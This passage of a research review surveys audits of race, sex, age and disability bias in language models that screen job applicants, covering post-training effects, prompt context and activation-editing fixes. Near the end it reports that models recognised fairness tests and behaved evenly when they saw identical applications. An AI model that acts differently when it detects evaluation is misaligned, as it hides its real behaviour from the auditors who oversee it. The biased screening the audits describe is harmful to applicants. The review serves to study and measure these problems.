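Bias can also depend on the combination of race and sex. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a randomised experiment from 2025 in which five leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men, although the candidates had identical qualifications. An audit that reports only the average for each race could miss this.

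The most recent of the large audits, Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), found almost no differences between groups. It sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, models shortlisted 56% of applicants overall, and the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points.

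### Would a copy of past hiring look like this?

A model that copied past hiring decisions should favour White applicants, as human employers have done. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compares 20 ready-to-use models with decades of experiments on human employers. The candidate profiles in the study state race, sex and disability outright instead of signalling them by name. The table shows how much more or less often each group received a positive answer than otherwise identical candidates.

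| Group | Human employers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Black, compared with White | 32% less | 9% more |
| Women, compared with men | 4% more | 13% more |
| Disabled, compared with non-disabled | 41% less | 6% less |

The models reverse the racial pattern, exaggerate the small advantage for women and keep a much weaker version of the penalty for disability, so copying cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-3.5-turbo did seem to copy employers in the audit by Gao and colleagues, with a gap slightly larger than the employers' 1.6 points. The embedding models also favoured White men, but they did not follow the make-up of each occupation. Female names did best for engineers and some other occupations, although only 15% of the engineers in that category are women. Wilson and Caliskan think these models treat "White" and "male" as a default.

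Amazon's experimental hiring tool copied bias from the historical data it learned from. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club" (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*). A general language model, by contrast, has not been trained on one company's hiring records.

### The effect of further training

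Many researchers suspect that post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, explains the preference for women and minorities. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), the published version of the teacher audit, proposes that efforts to correct bias during post-training caused the disparities. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for influences that models leave out of their written reasoning. Across six models and three tasks, all 22 gender biases it detected favoured women and all 21 racial biases favoured minorities. The paper offers overcorrection as a hypothesis and notes that a clean test would need to compare the same model before and after post-training.

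Wang and colleagues compared ten models before and after post-training. Post-training increased the advantage of women by 396% and that of Black candidates by 413%, and it increased the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. These percentages are large because the starting effects were tiny. The models also gave almost no weight to qualifications before post-training, which raised the weight on every qualification by 235% to 352%. Relative to the weight on qualifications, the advantages of women and Black candidates therefore grew somewhat, and the disability penalty shrank.

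Language models may treat disability differently because their post-training data mention it less often than gender or race. Of Olmo 3's safety training examples, 4.6% mention disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. Among examples that argue for a group's equal standing, disability appears 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race. This evidence comes from one model family and does not prove that adding such examples would remove the penalty.

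Post-training can also create a bias against older applicants, which few audits test for. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten models, before and after post-training, by having them choose between two candidates for an advertised job. Graduation year indicated each candidate's age. The post-trained models were 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants than the earlier versions, and the shift appeared in eight of the ten. In the Olmo models, whose intermediate versions are public, the age bias grew mainly during training on example answers. That stage also most improved the models' ability to choose candidates whose job titles, degrees and skills matched the advert.

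### Context, wording and the form of the question

The same model can be fair in one test and biased in another, and post-training does not explain the difference. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first gave models a résumé and an instruction not to discriminate. The gap between Black and White applicants was below 2 points in all four open models. The researchers then kept the instruction and added a real company's name, its location and a description of its culture. With details from Meta's careers page, the gap in Mistral Small grew from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

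Karvonen and Marks deleted every phrase about diversity from the careers page to test whether this language caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large without it. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning never mentioned race or sex, even on the 63 résumés where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's group.

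Their prompts mostly lacked a detailed job description, which may have affected the results. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found little or no bias on average when models had a clear description to match résumés against, even though the same models linked orthopaedic surgeons with men and obstetricians with women when asked to invent names. Among the exceptions, Nemotron gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 under Hispanic male names and 85 under South Asian female names.

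The evidence on wording is mixed. The differences between groups barely changed when Gaebler and colleagues tried four paraphrases of their prompt and a reminder of US anti-discrimination guidance. In Karvonen and Marks's realistic prompts, however, the gap reached 15 points for some combinations of model, context and anti-bias instruction. The wording of job adverts can matter too. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models played job seekers and rated their interest in adverts. Black personas gave the lowest ratings to adverts with coded exclusionary language, while the persona's sex made almost no difference.

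Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether bias in hiring depends on how models are asked to judge candidates. An earlier 2026 study of charity aid had reported that models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time but penalised some minorities when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal in hiring. Models rated candidates with Black names 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, about half the published effect and not significant after correction. With 12,000 extra ranked candidates, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the published one. The charity study had forced models to put identical requests in order, while Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, so forced choices may have caused part of the original reversal.

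### Accuracy and selection on the same candidates

Measuring accuracy requires candidates whose relative merit is known. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) created such candidates from 186 real job adverts. For each advert, they generated a résumé with exactly the required qualifications, then made a weaker copy by removing one to three of these, or a stronger copy by adding preferred ones. A good screener should always choose the stronger candidate. The researchers also made reworded copies with equal qualifications but different signals of race and sex, and a good screener should decline to choose between these. The table shows four models' results for software engineering jobs.

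| Model | Chose the stronger candidate | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 95% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 96% |

The ability to spot the stronger candidate does not go together with the ability to avoid arbitrary choices between equals. Gemma was nearly as good as Claude at spotting the stronger candidate, but when two candidates were equal it usually picked one for no valid reason. Llama rarely made that mistake, largely because it so often declined to choose, including when one candidate was better.

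Group differences also depended on whether the two candidates were equally qualified. When one was stronger, models wrongly preferred the weaker candidate, or failed to choose, at similar rates whatever the candidates' race or sex. When they were equally qualified and their résumés stated their group through an award or membership, models chose White men in 14% of cases and other groups in 24% on average. Llama 3's occupational leanings likewise mattered most in ambiguous sentences. A model can therefore have little performance bias and still show behaviour bias in close decisions, which are common when hundreds of qualified people apply. When forced to choose, GPT-5 selected the groups almost equally, but Claude Sonnet 4, the more accurate model, did not.

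Anzenberg and colleagues, who work for the hiring-software company Eightfold, compared the accuracy and selections of its product, Match Score, with those of nine language models on about 10,000 real applications from 2023 and 2024. They removed names and other personal details and counted a candidate as a positive if the employer later took a step such as interviewing, making an offer to or hiring that person. The impact ratio is the selection rate of the least selected group divided by that of the most selected. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

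| Model | AUC | Impact ratio by race |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The language models were almost equally accurate, yet their impact ratios differed widely, so an employer could not have predicted the selection gap from the AUC. The ratios have margins of error of roughly 0.04 to 0.08, so only the larger differences are reliable. Match Score's lead is weaker evidence than it looks because the company tested its own product and the labels are employers' past decisions, whose biases a model trained on hiring data could repeat.

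The direction of the gap also differs from the paired tests. GPT-4o selected 68.5% of White and 65.9% of Black applicants, and Llama 4 Maverick selected 56.9% and 53.7%. These small differences could be due to chance or to differences in the résumés. An impact ratio depends on everything in the résumés, whereas a paired test changes only the signals of group membership.

### Attempts to remove the bias

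Deleting names does little to remedy bias. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns, titles and colleges from the teachers' files, the ratios between groups hardly changed, and a simple classifier could still predict race and sex quite accurately from what was left. Karvonen and Marks showed that a single line in an otherwise anonymous application can be enough to produce bias. Models favoured applicants who belonged to an alumni network of Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

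They therefore edited the models' internal activity. First they averaged a model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading, over texts about Black people and again over texts about White people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction u that represents race. They then set every activation v to the midpoint b along that direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − b) × u

If Black-associated texts average 2 along this direction and White-associated texts average 6, the edit sets every activation's value along it to 4 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Karvonen and Marks did the same for sex, in every layer. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting, including where only the college indicated race, and usually below 1.

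After the edit, scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma 2, and 1.1 and 3.7 for two sizes of Gemma 3. In settings without bias, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8%. But a general exam does not measure whether the edited model still picks the better applicant, and Karvonen and Marks had no true labels to check this. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which customers of commercial models do not have.

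Castleman and colleagues argue for letting a model decline to choose and passing those cases to a person. This reduces arbitrary choices between equally qualified candidates but creates more work. A model that declines too readily, such as Llama 3.3 70B, also leaves many clear cases undecided.

### What names and laboratory prompts leave out

Besides race and sex, names can suggest social class, and some sound more foreign than others. Name frequency alone reversed the main result for embedding models. Comparing two names also doesn't show the effect of having a name at all. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) used résumés without names as a control. It found that one Gemini model scored an underqualified applicant lower with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name, while one Claude model scored a well-qualified applicant higher with either a male or a female name.

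Models can also recognize when they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four applications that were identical except for the names, and the models ranked the candidates equally in every case. When later asked what the request had been for, the models said in their own words that it was a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also ranked candidates equally when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties may reflect the identical text more than caution about race. Because this test could not reveal a preference, the researchers had to hide the comparison among applications of varying quality. In that version, being first on the list improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any difference between groups.

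In real hiring, a model may only summarise applications for a person or another model to judge. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) studied nearly a million such summaries by four models. The facts stayed largely the same whatever the applicant's name, but the evaluative wording varied, mostly in extreme cases. When a second model made hiring decisions from the summaries, this variation made the decisions unstable in both directions, so a test of the average gap could miss it.

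Most audits also test one model at a time, although many employers may screen the same applicant with similar models. In the experiment by Bone and colleagues, post-training made the ten models agree more. The share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. After post-training, this share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined by race, sex and age, and age accounted for most of the difference.
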